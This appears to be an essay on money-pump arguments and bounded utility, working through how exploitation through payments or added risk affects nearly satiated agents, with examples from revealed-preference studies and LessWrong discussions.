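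On a plateau, a payment from the agent's surplus can't serve as this price. An agent with $1,200 and a plateau that starts at $1,000 is as well off after paying $20, so A with $20 less is not a souring of A. The agent will pay, and the exploiter will keep the money. But Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability doesn't cover this case. It forbids an agent that understands the whole situation from ending up with X− when it could have refused all offers and kept X, but only if the agent prefers X to X−. He grants in a footnote that there is "nothing irrational about freely losing money" if one doesn't prefer having more of it.

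A larger payment can still be a souring. If this agent feels a gain of 0.05 from a swap, it will pay up to $250, and any price above $200 takes it below the plateau. An exploiter who doesn't know the size of the surplus may charge too little to do any harm.

Under Gustafsson's definition, however, a souring need not involve money. A coffee drinker with millions to spare may still dislike waiting, so an exploiter can ask for a minute in the queue instead. Being satiated with money therefore protects an agent only if the exploiter will accept nothing else. An agent might conceivably not care about anything that comes in small enough amounts. For that case, Gustafsson suggests a variant in which the agent incurs the loss only with some probability.

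The extended upfront pump, which Gustafsson calls the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, needs the further assumption that the agent's preferences survive a uniform monetary sweetening, such as an extra penny on every option. We can see how such a scheme works from a chain in which the agent prefers each item to the one before it:

A, C, B, A less 1¢, C less 1¢, B less 1¢, A less 2¢, and so on.

An exploiter can extend the chain to 100 million laps and make the offers in reverse order, starting with A minus $1,000,000. An agent with foresight, reasoning backward as in the shorter upfront pump, accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000 for what it already had.

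The assumption is strong for an agent with a curved utility function, because a penny matters more to it when it is poor. The model agent with $1,000 and a felt gain of 0.00001 would pay at most about $20 for a single swap. But each step of the chain takes only a penny, and the agent's preferences stay the same until it has about $230 left, when a penny is worth as much to it as the swap. An exploiter who stops there can collect about $770, which lowers the agent's utility by a tenth of its whole range. The plateau agent with $1,200 loses no utility over the first $200, but if its felt gain is above 0.00001, the chain can continue until it has no money.

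This partly answers Burros's 1974 objection that agents with cyclic preferences need only suffer negligible losses. Gustafsson also endorses Schick's reply that a payment of any size is enough for the argument, since the exploitation signals irrationality regardless of the amount. That reply works for an agent that loses a billionth of its utility range, but not for one that pays out of a true surplus and so loses no utility.

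### Measuring incoherence in dollars

GARP is a crude test for people who make small mistakes, because a record of purchases either satisfies it or doesn't. Economists have therefore looked for ways to grade violations, often in money. Afriat proposed shrinking every budget by the same factor *e* until the loops disappear. For a given *e*, we infer that the shopper likes *x*ₜ at least as much as *x*ₛ only if *e* times the cost of *x*ₜ is at least what *x*ₛ would have cost. His efficiency index is the highest *e* at which the record satisfies GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the fruit example it is 0.8, because 80% of $5 is the $4 that the other bundle cost. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-fit in optimizing models*, interprets the index as a margin of error that we allow the shopper.

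Echenique and colleagues instead ask how much money a trader could extract. For a loop of *n* purchases, their money pump index is

Σ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ,

where the sums run over the loop and the purchase after the last is the first. The top is the trader's profit and the bottom is what the shopper spent. The fruit shopper scores 2/10, or 20%.

The two indices can give very different results. Echenique and colleagues construct a loop of three purchases in which two of the comparisons are exact ties. Shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the ties, so the efficiency index is 1, the score of a perfectly consistent shopper. But with one choice of numbers, the shopper spends $1.20 and a trader could take $0.99 of it, which gives a money pump index of about 83%.

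They used supermarket scanner records of 494 households that shopped at four stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They kept fourteen product categories, such as bacon, coffee, eggs and ice cream, and added up each household's purchases over four-week periods, which gave 26 observations per household. Since 26 observations allow about 4 × 10²⁵ loops, they checked only loops of two, three or four observations.

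They found that 396 of the 494 households violated GARP at least once. The violations were mostly small, with a typical index of about 6%, or $12.80 a month for a household that spent the average $213 on food. The paper describes its arbitrager as a fictional character, and no trader took this money.

They also tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations, because the data used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less with coupons. At the usual 5% level, they could not reject that every household was rational. They acknowledge that the test rejects too rarely, so this is only modest evidence that the households were consistent. The test assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household at every purchase compared, which they consider reasonable for groceries.

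Lanier and colleagues criticise averaging the index over a household's violations. In one of their examples, a slight change to one purchase removes two of four violations, yet the average amount a trader could extract rises from $1.50 to $2. They prefer the total a trader could extract with the best possible strategy, which is $2 both before and after the change.

None of these figures measures how much the money matters to the agent who loses it. On the fast exponential curve, losing $12.80 lowers an agent's utility by about 0.007 of its range if it starts with $300, but by only about 0.000006 if it starts with $1,000, which is roughly 1,100 times less. On the slower curve *w*/(*w* + 100), the ratio is only about eight. The plateau agent with $1,200 loses no utility, although a trader would make the same profit from all of these agents.

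Dividing by spending, as the money pump index does, helps only in part. For any bounded, increasing utility function, the utility lost when wealth falls by a fixed percentage shrinks toward zero as wealth grows, because utility before and after the loss approaches the same limit. On the slower curve, losing 6% of wealth lowers utility by about 0.005 at $1,000 and 0.00006 at $100,000. The same percentage loss would lower utility equally at any level of wealth if utility were the logarithm of wealth, but the logarithm is unbounded.

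This may matter for the supermarket data too. Echenique and colleagues found higher scores among poorer households, as well as among older, less educated and smaller ones. If a dollar is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one, the scores understate the difference in how much inconsistency harms them.

Some measures of inconsistency don't use money. Houtman and Maks, for example, count how many observations one has to drop before the rest are consistent. Their count doesn't depend on what a dollar is worth, but it does depend on non-satiation, because without that assumption there would be no violations to count.

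### Does the resource have to be linear in utility?

Commenters on Wentworth's post on measuring sticks disagreed about a related point. One took a measuring stick to be a resource that an agent can trade in fixed proportion to utility, and objected that most people get strongly diminishing returns from almost every resource. Another replied that the proportion need not be fixed, as long as the agent can trade the resource for things it cares about and having more of the resource is never worse.

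The second condition is too weak, because more money is also never worse for an agent on a plateau or one with a constant utility function, and we have seen that a constant function fits any behaviour. But if we require more to be strictly better, Afriat's theorem supports the reply. GARP depends only on how a shopper ranks bundles, so diminishing returns don't affect whether a record of purchases violates it.

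Whether linearity matters also depends on the kind of pump. Lanier and colleagues describe a shopper who first buys one unit of each of two goods at $1 per unit, spending $2, and then buys two units of each at $2 per unit, spending $8. Buying the larger bundle first and the smaller one second would have cost $4 each time, or $2 less in total. A trader can therefore pump $2 from the shopper by losing $2 in the first period and making $4 in the second. Yet the shopper satisfies GARP, because the $2 they spent in the first period could not have bought the larger bundle. Lanier and colleagues suggest that these might be festive goods, which people buy more of in the holiday season despite the higher prices.

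Another explanation is that the value of money changed. The condition on λ₁ and λ₂ becomes −2λ₁ + 4λ₂ ≤ 0, which holds if a dollar was worth at least twice as much to the shopper in the first period as in the second. Saving $4 in the second period would then have been worth no more to the shopper than the extra $2 spent in the first.

Lanier and colleagues show that a shopper is immune to every pump of this general kind only if their purchases fit a utility function that subtracts spending dollar for dollar, so that utility is linear in money. If the trader may not lose money in any round, immunity requires only GARP. The dean never loses money in a round, so his scheme doesn't need the candidate's utility to be linear. A pump that pays the agent in some rounds and charges it in others does need utility to be close to linear in money, because otherwise the agent may have good reasons to accept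 the whole series.

*Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics 2012) proves that the linear model fits the same purchases as the ordinary one if the marginal utility of money can vary between purchases. Sákovics thinks this marginal utility is roughly constant in the short run, and would replace GARP with a test that assumes it is. That assumption seems reasonable for a household's weekly shopping, but not for an agent that moves between poverty and near satiation while we observe it.

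Linearity matters most when we measure the size of a loss. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader can extract equals the least utility that the shopper could have wasted, but they measure that utility in dollars, net of spending. An agent with bounded utility can't value money linearly over an unlimited range, because a rising straight line eventually passes any bound. Its utility may still be nearly linear over small sums, so we can estimate the utility lost by multiplying the payment by the marginal utility of a dollar at the agent's current wealth. At a wealth of $1,000, the $3 that Wentworth's pizza buyer loses is about 0.0000014 of the utility range on the fast curve and 0.00025 on the slow one. Both agents have wasted money by their own standards, but the agent with the slow curve loses about 180 times as much of its utility range.

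## What a pump takes as the agent grows richer

The marginal utility of a dollar doesn't by itself determine how many dollars an exploiter will ask for. An agent near its utility bound parts with money easily, so an exploiter who knows this can charge it more. Whether a pump does less harm to a richer agent therefore depends on how the exploiter sets the price.

Take the model agent again, with utility *u* = 1 − exp(−*w*/100) for money and circular preferences over A, B and C. Its shortfall is about 0.37 when it has $100 and about 0.000045 when it has $1,000. Paying out *D* dollars multiplies the shortfall by exp(*D*/100), so the agent loses

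exp(−*w*/100) × (exp(*D*/100) − 1)

in utility.

This formula includes the payments but not the gains the agent feels from each trade. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a disagreement about whether those gains count. One participant pointed out that an agent must get some surplus from each trade, or it wouldn't trade. Another replied that the agent doesn't keep the surplus, because it trades back everything it receives and ends up with strictly less than it had. The reply seems right for the model agent, which cares about which item it has and gets nothing from swapping itself. But someone who enjoys swapping, as some gamblers enjoy betting, is paying for entertainment.

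### A dollar a trade

Suppose the exploiter charges everyone $1 per swap, and the agent sees each swap as a gain of 0.01 in utility. A dollar is worth about 0.0037 to the agent when it has $100 and about 0.0000005 when it has $1,000. Both are less than 0.01, so it accepts the trade in either case.

One cycle of three trades takes $3 from either agent. It lowers the poorer agent's utility by about 0.011 and the richer agent's by about 0.0000014. The richer agent's utility loss is smaller by a factor of exp(9), or about 8,000, although the exploiter makes the same profit from both.

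That factor depends heavily on the curve. On the slower curve *w*/(*w* + 100), the utility lost with the same $3 is only about thirty times smaller at $1,000 than at $100.

In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) describes an even gentler exploiter, Mr Whippee, a kindly ice cream seller who wants his customers to have the ice cream they prefer. He lets them decide how small a fee to pay, and insists on one only as a token gesture. A customer called Jones still makes a series of trades that leave her with less money and nothing to show for it, which Dougherty takes as an apparent sign that her preferences are irrational. If Jones is close to satiated, though, paying the fee barely reduces her utility.

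### The most the agent will pay

A less kindly seller would charge the agent's reservation price. To find it, we set the utility lost by paying *p* equal to the felt gain *g*:

exp(−(*w* − *p*)/100) − exp(−*w*/100) = *g*.

Dividing both sides by exp(−*w*/100) gives exp(*p*/100) − 1 = *g* exp(*w*/100), and so

*p* = 100 ln(1 + *g* exp(*w*/100)).

With a felt gain of 0.01, this is 100 ln(1 + 0.01 exp(*w*/100)). (Strictly, the agent accepts any price just below this one, and is indifferent at the price itself.)

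An agent with $100 will pay about $2.68 for the first swap. That leaves it slightly poorer, so it values each dollar slightly more and pays $2.61 for the second swap and $2.55 for the third, for a total of about $7.84. An agent with $1,000 will pay about $540 for the first swap, $69 for the second and $40 for the third, for a total of about $650.

Both agents lose 0.03 in utility. The exploiter sets each price so that the utility the agent loses by paying equals its felt gain from the trade, and three felt gains of 0.01 add up to 0.03 however rich the agent is. The shape of the curve affects only how many dollars the agent loses. On the slower curve, a cycle takes about $11 from an agent with $100 and $273 from one with $1,000.

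If an agent on the exponential curve starts out extremely rich, its shortfall after one cycle is almost exactly 0.03, which leaves it with about $351. Starting with even more money doesn't help, since an agent that starts with $1 million ends up with about the same amount as one that starts with $1,000.

An agent with almost no use for money still loses so much utility by handing it over because the felt gain from a swap has stayed the same while the value of money has fallen. At $1,000, the agent values one swap about 220 times as much as all the additional money it could ever receive. This isn't absurd, since the candidate in the dean's office might become so rich that he hardly notices his salary and still care about being called a full professor.

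Something similar may happen with health. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, report that the share of total resources Americans spent on health care rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. They argue that this can be a rational response to growing richer, because additional purchases, such as a third car, add less and less to someone's life while an extra year of life keeps its value. Their model requires the utility of consumption to flatten quickly enough, which they note any bounded utility function eventually does.

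### A gain no larger than the shortfall

In other cases, the items matter only because they serve the same goal as the money. If Robert, the hospital administrator, has almost enough money to save every patient on his list, changing suppliers can save at most the few who remain. The gain he perceives from changing should then be no larger than his shortfall from saving everyone.

Suppose the model agent's felt gain from a trade is at most *s*, its shortfall before the trade. It won't accept a price that lowers its utility by more than this gain, so its shortfall after the trade is at most 2*s*. A series of *n* trades can therefore multiply the shortfall by at most 2ⁿ, whatever the shape of the utility curve.

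On the exponential curve, losing 100 ln 2 dollars, or about $69, doubles the agent's shortfall at any level of wealth. If the agent has $1,000 and its felt gain is always as large as this limit allows, it pays about $69 for each of the three swaps, or $208 in total. The cycle multiplies the shortfall by eight, from about 0.000045 to 0.00036, so the agent loses about 0.0003 in utility. This is about a hundredth of what it lost when its felt gain was fixed at 0.01.

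The limit doesn't help the agent with $100. Its shortfall is 0.37, far more than a felt gain of 0.01, so it pays the same prices as before and loses the same 0.03.

| Price of each swap | Paid from $100 | Utility lost | Paid from $1,000 | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $1 | $3 | 0.011 | $3 | 0.0000014 |
| Reservation price, felt gain always 0.01 | $7.84 | 0.03 | $650 | 0.03 |
| Reservation price, felt gain limited by the shortfall | $7.84 | 0.03 | $208 | 0.0003 |

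The doubling limit protects an agent less if its utility curve flattens slowly. With utility *w*/(*w* + 100), an agent with $1,000 has a shortfall of 0.09. It can pay up to $550 for the first swap, $275 for the second and $137.50 for the third. Paying these amounts raises its shortfall to 0.73, so a single cycle can lower its utility by almost two-thirds of the full range. To lose as little utility as the agent on the exponential curve, it would have to start with about $2.2 million, and it would still lose $1.9 million in one cycle.

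An agent's felt gain could also be a smaller fraction of its shortfall. If it is always a tenth, each trade on the exponential curve costs about $9.53 and multiplies the shortfall by 1.1. The agent pays the same prices for the same swaps at $1,000 as at $100, but one cycle lowers its utility by 0.12 at $100 and by only 0.000015 at $1,000. So when everything the agent cares about shrinks in proportion to its shortfall, the most an exploiter can charge per trade on this curve stays fixed.

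### Running the pump again

The dean intended to continue after the first cycle. Each payment moves the agent further below its utility bound, where the next payment lowers its utility more, so small losses may grow.

When the felt gain equals the whole shortfall, the change is quick. The agent with $1,000 pays $208 in every cycle, but each cycle costs it eight times as much utility as the last:

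| Cycle | Money left | Utility lost in this cycle | Utility lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $792 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | $584 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 |
| 3 | $376 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| 4 | $168 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The agent therefore loses about 0.19 over four cycles, some 600 times as much as in the first cycle alone. If the felt gain grows with the shortfall only until it reaches 0.01, the agent loses less, but still about 0.05 over four cycles.

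Starting closer to the bound protects an agent for only a little longer, because each trade can double its shortfall. An agent with a shortfall of 0.000045 can reach a shortfall above 0.1 in 12 trades. An agent with a shortfall of one billionth, about 45,000 times closer to its bound, can reach the same point in 27 trades. The extra wealth protects it for 15 more trades, or five cycles.

If the exploiter charges only $1 a trade, the pump does most of its harm later. The first 200 cycles take $600 from the agent with $1,000 and lower its utility by less than 0.02. The next 100 cycles take another $300 and lower it by 0.35. With $100 left, the agent loses as much utility in each cycle as an agent that started with $100. With a felt gain of 0.01, it will keep paying until it has no money left.

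When the felt gain is always 0.01 and the exploiter charges the reservation price, the agent loses 0.03 in utility each cycle, but the exploiter's income falls. An agent with $1,000 pays $650 in the first cycle, $69 in the second and $41 in the third. An exploiter interested only in money might leave after the first cycle, when the agent has lost just 0.03 in utility. The agent could go through 33 cycles before it ran out of money.

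These calculations assume that the agent has no income. If it earns at least $3 during each cycle of a $3 pump, it doesn't get poorer, and no cycle lowers its utility by more than the first did. It would need to earn $208 per cycle to offset the pump that doubles the agent's shortfall with every trade. An agent can therefore stay close to its bound while being pumped only if it earns money as fast as the exploiter takes it.

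### Surplus money goes first

If utility stops rising above some level of wealth, an agent richer than that loses no utility in the early trades. The agent with $1,200 whose utility levels off at $1,000 has a $200 surplus, so at $1 a trade it can go through 66 cycles and two more trades before it loses any utility.

An agent with a $200 surplus loses no utility on the first $200 it pays, but it does on every dollar after that. The surplus protects it against an exploiter who charges little and soon leaves, but not against one who charges the reservation price. If the felt gain from each swap is 0.01, the agent will pay $210 for the first swap, which is its $200 surplus plus $10 that it minds losing. It then pays $10 for each of the next two. Over the cycle it pays $230 and its utility falls by 0.03. An agent with no surplus would lose the same amount of utility but pay only $30.

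The pump also uses up the agent's surplus. If the agent earns nothing to replace it, a second exploiter who charges $1 a trade will lower the agent's utility with every dollar taken. An agent that has already paid $200 without noticing any harm could easily assume, wrongly, that losing the next $200 would be harmless too.

If the felt gain can't exceed the shortfall, however, an agent on the plateau has no reason to pay for a swap, because its shortfall is zero and so its felt gain is too. It may be willing to give away some of its surplus, which it doesn't care about, but it will refuse any trade that would take it below $1,000. *Money pumping*, a LessWrong post, suggests that an exploiter can make a trade attractive to an indifferent agent by adding a tiny trinket, and then get the trinkets back later. This won't work on an agent that already has everything it wants, because it won't want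 the trinket.

A one-dollar difference in wealth can remove this immunity. An agent with $1,000 would refuse the first trade, but one with $999 has a shortfall of 0.001 and might pay $1 for a swap, then $2, then $4, and so on, doubling its shortfall each time. Nine trades could take $511 and lower its utility by 0.511.

### When the stakes shrink

Let *D* be the total amount the exploiter takes before the pump stops, less anything the agent earns in the meantime. An agent with starting wealth *w* loses *u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − *D*) in utility. If its utility keeps rising toward an upper limit, *u*(*w*) approaches that limit as the agent gets richer. The loss then shrinks toward zero exactly when *u*(*w* − *D*) also approaches the limit, which requires the remaining wealth, *w* − *D*, to grow without bound.

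One cycle at $1 a trade leaves the agent with *w* − 3 dollars, and one cycle at $69 a trade leaves it with *w* − 208. Both amounts grow without limit as *w* grows, so the loss in utility shrinks toward zero. One cycle at the reservation price with a felt gain of 0.01 never leaves the agent with more than about $351, however large *w* is, so the loss in utility doesn't shrink.

The condition also allows some very large payments. On the slower curve, three trades that each double the shortfall take about seven-eighths of a rich agent's money. A richer agent's remaining eighth is a larger sum, so the utility lost in the three trades shrinks toward zero as starting wealth grows. An agent that starts with $1,000 loses 0.64 in utility, but one that starts with $2.2 million loses only 0.0003.

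An agent with logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, also minds losing $3 less as it grows richer. So diminishing returns can be enough to reduce the utility lost from a fixed payment, even without a bound. A bound eventually reduces the utility lost from paying a fixed percentage of wealth too.

As an agent with bounded utility grows richer, the utility it loses by making a fixed payment may rise for a while before it falls. Such an agent may be indifferent to most sums and care a great deal about one threshold. Someone who needs $500 for an operation would lose little by going from $100 to $97, but a lot by going from $501 to $498. If the utility curve never gets steeper, as with the exponential curve, the loss falls with every increase in wealth.

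We also can't hold the number of cycles fixed unless something stops the pump. If the exploiter continues until the agent has no money, the agent loses all the utility its money gave it, which is 0.63 for the agent with $100 and 0.99995 for the agent with $1,000. So the richer agent loses more utility from ruin, even though it loses less from the next $3.

### What stops a pump

People with circular preferences seem to exist, but it is hard to find anyone who has lost a fortune because of them. The person who started the LessWrong discussion had been looking for real examples for months. The closest examples they had found, such as overdraft fees and the exploitation of addiction, looked more like swindles or personal failings.

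One reason may be that people notice they are being exploited. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes several experiments on preference reversal, an inconsistency between what people choose and how they price it. Offered a likely small prize or an unlikely large one, many people choose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Chu and Chu put people who did this through cycles of trades that lost them money. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new bets. Cherry and Shogren later found that hypothetical examples of money pumps had similar effects, even though the participants lost nothing.

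Loomes and colleagues attribute the learning in the first kind of experiment to the "sobering effect" of losing money within minutes of a choice. This effect may be weaker for a nearly satiated agent. Suppose the model agent pays $1 a trade and stops once a single cycle lowers its utility by at least 0.001. If it starts with $100, it stops after one cycle, having lost $3 and 0.011 in utility. If it starts with $1,000, it stops after 221 cycles, having lost $663 and about 0.034 in utility. The richer agent loses about three times as much utility because its early losses are too small to make it stop.

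The agent would notice a faster pump sooner. If every trade doubles the shortfall, the same agent stops after two cycles, with a total loss of 0.003. The second kind of experiment suggests that an agent can stop even before it feels a loss. If someone explains the pump to it, or if it works out that it is paying for the item it already had, it can stop while its losses are still negligible.

An agent can also refuse certain offers without understanding them. Loomes and colleagues think blatant money pumps occur in ordinary life mostly as confidence tricks, and that people probably avoid these more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by having consistent preferences. As Levy (2014) says of some long-standing objections to money-pump arguments, an agent may escape exploitation without getting rid of the irrationality that made it possible.

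A rich agent can benefit especially from a simple rule, such as never paying more than $1 for a swap, however much it wants the swap. If the model agent has $1,000 and a felt gain of 0.01, this rule reduces the utility it loses per cycle from 0.03 to 0.0000014. If it has $100, the loss falls only from 0.03 to 0.011. The rule doesn't stop the pump in either case, but it slows it down, giving the richer agent hundreds of cycles to notice the pump.

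*Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped*, also on LessWrong, points out that foresight can also protect an agent from the standard pump, even if each swap costs only a penny. This works for an agent at $1,000 on the exponential curve, which still wants every dollar. But an agent with a large surplus has no reason to refuse the swaps, because it doesn't mind the loss it foresees at the end of the cycle.

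A commenter on the post described a pump that works even on an agent with foresight, because there is no later trade to foresee. The exploiter gives the agent A, B or C at random, with equal probability, and then offers a single swap for the item the agent prefers to the one it has, at the price of a penny. The agent accepts whichever item it has. Since each item is swapped for a different one, the agent still has an equal chance of ending up with A, B or C, but it is always a penny poorer.

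Gustafsson's upfront pump also takes a single payment, and it works on agents that do look ahead. If the exploiter can charge the reservation price, that payment lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 at either level of wealth, a third of the loss from a full cycle. In dollars, the richer agent loses far more than a third, paying $540 of the $650 it would have paid over the full cycle. So foresight may limit how often an agent pays without making the first payment small.

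Another commenter expected an agent that understood its own flaw to charge itself an internal tax on trades among the affected items. In the model, the tax must be at least as large as the felt gain to prevent every paid swap. A $5 tax would protect the agent with $100, which would pay at most $2.68 for its first swap, but would do little to deter the agent with $1,000. The tax therefore has to be in units of utility or rise steeply with wealth.

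Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested that an exploiter's profit on each trade is usually too small to be worth the trouble, and that finding someone's circular preferences takes time and computation. One thought that an exploiter would typically manage only a few rounds before the victim noticed the loop and changed their mind. A few rounds at $1 a trade would do almost no harm to an agent near its bound, but a few at the reservation price could take most of its money.

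Lanier and colleagues give a reason to think that exploiters need little information. They consider a shopper whose prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, and a trader who knows how often each price and each purchase occurs but can't predict either. In the long run, this trader can make as much per period, on average, as one who knows everything in advance. The result concerns the trader's profit in an idealised market, so it doesn't show that such traders are common. It also assumes that the shopper's pattern stays the same, which is doubtful for an agent that grows poorer with every round.

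An agent can also trade in circles without anyone planning it. One participant in the discussion recalled trying to trade up to a better weapon in EverQuest, an online game. After a chain of deals, he ended up with his original weapon and considerably less money. This may have been bad bargaining rather than circular preferences. But the money went to a series of other players, none of whom needed to know about the rest of the chain, so the scarcity of deliberate exploiters wouldn't have protected him.

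## Payment in risk instead of money

An exploiter can ask a nearly satiated agent to accept a risk instead of paying money. The dean could have swapped contract A for C on condition that the candidate draw from a bag of 1,000 marbles, one of them black, and hand over everything he owns if he draws the black one. The candidate would almost certainly keep his money, but he would have accepted a 0.1% chance of ruin, which he may mind a great deal even if he wouldn't miss $20.

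### Why probability doesn't run into satiation

Suppose an agent that maximises expected utility prefers X to Y, and has a chance *p* of getting X and otherwise gets Y. Its expected utility is

U(Y) + *p* × (U(X) − U(Y)).

The difference in brackets is positive, so expected utility rises linearly with *p* until X is certain. Probability therefore meets both of Wentworth's conditions for a measuring stick, since more of it is better and amounts of it add. If utility is bounded, it cannot rise linearly with money over an unlimited range.

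Experimental economists have used this property for decades. Some theories apply only to risk-neutral people, who care about a gamble's average payoff and not its spread. Few people are risk neutral about money, so experimenters sometimes pay them in lottery tickets, each of which adds to the chance of winning a fixed prize. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, explain that subjects should then try to collect as many tickets as they can on average. This requires only that they prefer a higher chance of the prize (monotonicity) and that they treat a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as the equivalent single gamble (reduction of compound lotteries).

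A pump that adds risk instead of taking money doesn't fit every definition of exploitation. Bales requires a guaranteed loss, and a candidate who draws a white marble has lost nothing. But the principle in *Money-Pump Arguments* covers prospects. A prospect with a higher chance of ruin seems to count as soured even if the outcome is no worse, because the agent has made its position worse by its own standards before anyone draws a marble.

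An agent can be exploited through added risk only if it can still lose something it values. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is therefore immune. So is an agent whose goal is permanently met, such as one that only wanted a certain theorem to be proved at least once.

### Little to gain and much to lose

The model agent gets a utility of 1 − exp(−*w*/100) from having *w* dollars, so losing everything would reduce its utility to 0. With $1,000, its utility is about 0.99995, only 0.000045 below the upper bound of 1, so almost any change that matters to it is a loss.

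A risk *r* of losing everything lowers an agent's expected utility by *r* × *u*(*w*), where *w* is its wealth. For a 0.1% risk, the reduction is about 0.0010 at $1,000 and 0.0006 at $100, so the richer agent loses more utility. If both agents instead pay the same dollar amount, the richer one loses far less utility than the poorer one.

| Utility of wealth | $1 from $100 | $1 when rich | 0.1% risk at $100 | 0.1% risk when rich |
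|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−*w*/100), rich at $1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0000005 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |
| *w*/(*w* + 100), rich at $1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00008 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Straight line to $1,000, then flat, rich at $1,200 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The agent on the plateau can give away $200 without losing any utility, but it has no surplus of safety to give away.

The exploiter may not care whether it charges the agent money or makes the agent accept a risk of losing money. If the agent has $1,000, a 0.1% chance of taking all of it is worth $1 on average, the same as charging $1. But on the exponential curve, the agent loses about 2,200 times as much expected utility by accepting the risk as by paying the dollar. If the agent has $100, a 0.1% chance of taking all of it is worth ten cents on average, and the agent loses only 1.7 times as much expected utility by accepting the risk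 as by paying ten cents.

A richer agent loses more expected utility from a fixed risk of ruin, whether or not its utility is bounded. If utility is bounded, a 0.1% risk can never lower expected utility by more than a thousandth of the utility range, but if it is unbounded, the loss can grow without limit as the agent gets richer.

The asymmetry also limits the risks a nearly satiated agent should take for further gains. If the model agent accepts a risk *r* of losing everything in exchange for a chance at unlimited wealth, its expected utility is 1 − *r*, so it should accept only if *r* is below its shortfall. The limit is about 37% when the agent has $100 and 0.0045% when it has $1,000.

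*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses the same reasoning to ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for rapid economic growth from AI. In its model, the yearly utility of consuming *c* is *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where death has a utility of zero and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, utility stays below *ū*. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times what an average American now consumes in a year.

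When γ is 2, that American already has six-sevenths of the highest possible utility. Infinite consumption would add only the last seventh, so it would be worth an extinction risk of at most 1/7, or about 14%, if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever. But Jones assumes consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. After discounting, that growth provides half of the missing utility, so the acceptable risk falls to 7.1%. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2.6%. With logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. He presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend heavily on the assumed value of a year of life.

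### How much risk the agent will accept

In a pump, the agent accepts a risk only if it costs less than the felt gain, *g*, so the most it will accept is

*r* = *g*/*u*(*w*).

Near the bound, *u*(*w*) is almost 1, so the most risk the agent will accept is almost exactly *g*. Economists can measure utility in a similar way, and *Explaining the BDM* uses a cheeseburger as an example. We set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $20 at 1. If someone is then indifferent between a cheeseburger and a chance *p* of winning $20, the cheeseburger has a utility of *p*. A price in dollars would also reflect how much the person minds losing a dollar.

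With a felt gain of 0.01, the model agent will accept a risk *r* of about 1.0% per swap when it has $1,000 and 1.6% when it has $100. The poorer agent accepts more risk because it has less to lose. If the agent draws its marble after every swap and keeps trading as long as it survives, its chance of surviving *n* swaps is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to one half after about 69 swaps at $1,000 and about 44 at $100.

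If the felt gain can't exceed the shortfall, the agent with $1,000 accepts a risk of at most 0.0045% per swap. It would willingly pay the dean $20 but would refuse his bag of 1,000 marbles. An exploiter who knows this can offer a larger bag, with one black marble in about 22,000. The agent then has a 50% chance of ruin after about 15,000 swaps, which would take about 42 years at one swap a day or a little over four hours at one a second.

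So even when a pump imposes risk instead of taking money, each swap does little harm to an agent that has little to gain from swapping. But an agent that pays money gets poorer, so each dollar matters more to it, and it may eventually notice what is happening. If it accepts risk instead and survives, it is as rich as before and will accept the same risk again. It may lose nothing for thousands of swaps and then lose everything, so the "sobering effect" that Loomes and colleagues described comes too late.

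The agent in the previous section stopped once a cycle lowered its utility by 0.001. When every payment doubled its shortfall, it escaped after two cycles. If each cycle instead exposes it to a risk, and its felt gain is limited to 0.000045, each cycle lowers its expected utility by about 0.00014, however many it has survived, so the loss never reaches the 0.001 at which it would stop. To protect itself, it would have to count both the risks it has already run and those it expects to run.

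If the agent puts off all the draws until the end, the risks it has already accepted lower its expected utility, so its shortfall grows with every swap. If its felt gain is always as large as the shortfall, the shortfall doubles each time and passes one half on the 14th swap. The felt gain could grow this way only if the items might help with the accumulated risk, for example as safeguards. If they are useless against it, the felt gain stays at 0.000045, and the same loss takes more than 10,000 swaps.

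### The price of protection

An exploiter can also sell safety for money. Suppose the model agent faces a 1% risk of losing everything, and someone offers to remove that risk for a price *p*. The agent is indifferent when its utility after paying equals its expected utility with the risk:

*u*(*w* − *p*) = 0.99 × *u*(*w*).

The agent will pay about $540 to avoid the risk when it has $1,000, but only about $1.70 when it has $100. The average loss from the risk is 1% of its wealth in both cases, $10 or $1, so it will pay 54 times the average loss at the higher wealth and 1.7 times at the lower.

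The amount an agent will pay depends on its utility curve. With utility *w*/(*w* + 100), an agent with $1,000 will pay $100, and an agent with $100 will pay $1.98. An agent with $1,200 on the plateau will pay $210, which is $10 more than its whole surplus. In every case, the richer agent pays more because it has more to protect and loses less utility from the payment.

The difference is larger still for very small risks. Ronald Howard introduced the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, as a unit for comparing hazards. *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*, in Scientific American, puts the risk of running a marathon at about seven micromorts. *On fates comparable to death* (Howard, 1984) added a similar unit for severe disability, so that people could decide consistently which dangers to accept and which to pay to avoid. If losing everything counts as death for the model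 agent, it will pay about $2.18 to remove one micromort when it has $1,000, and less than a fiftieth of a cent when it has $100.

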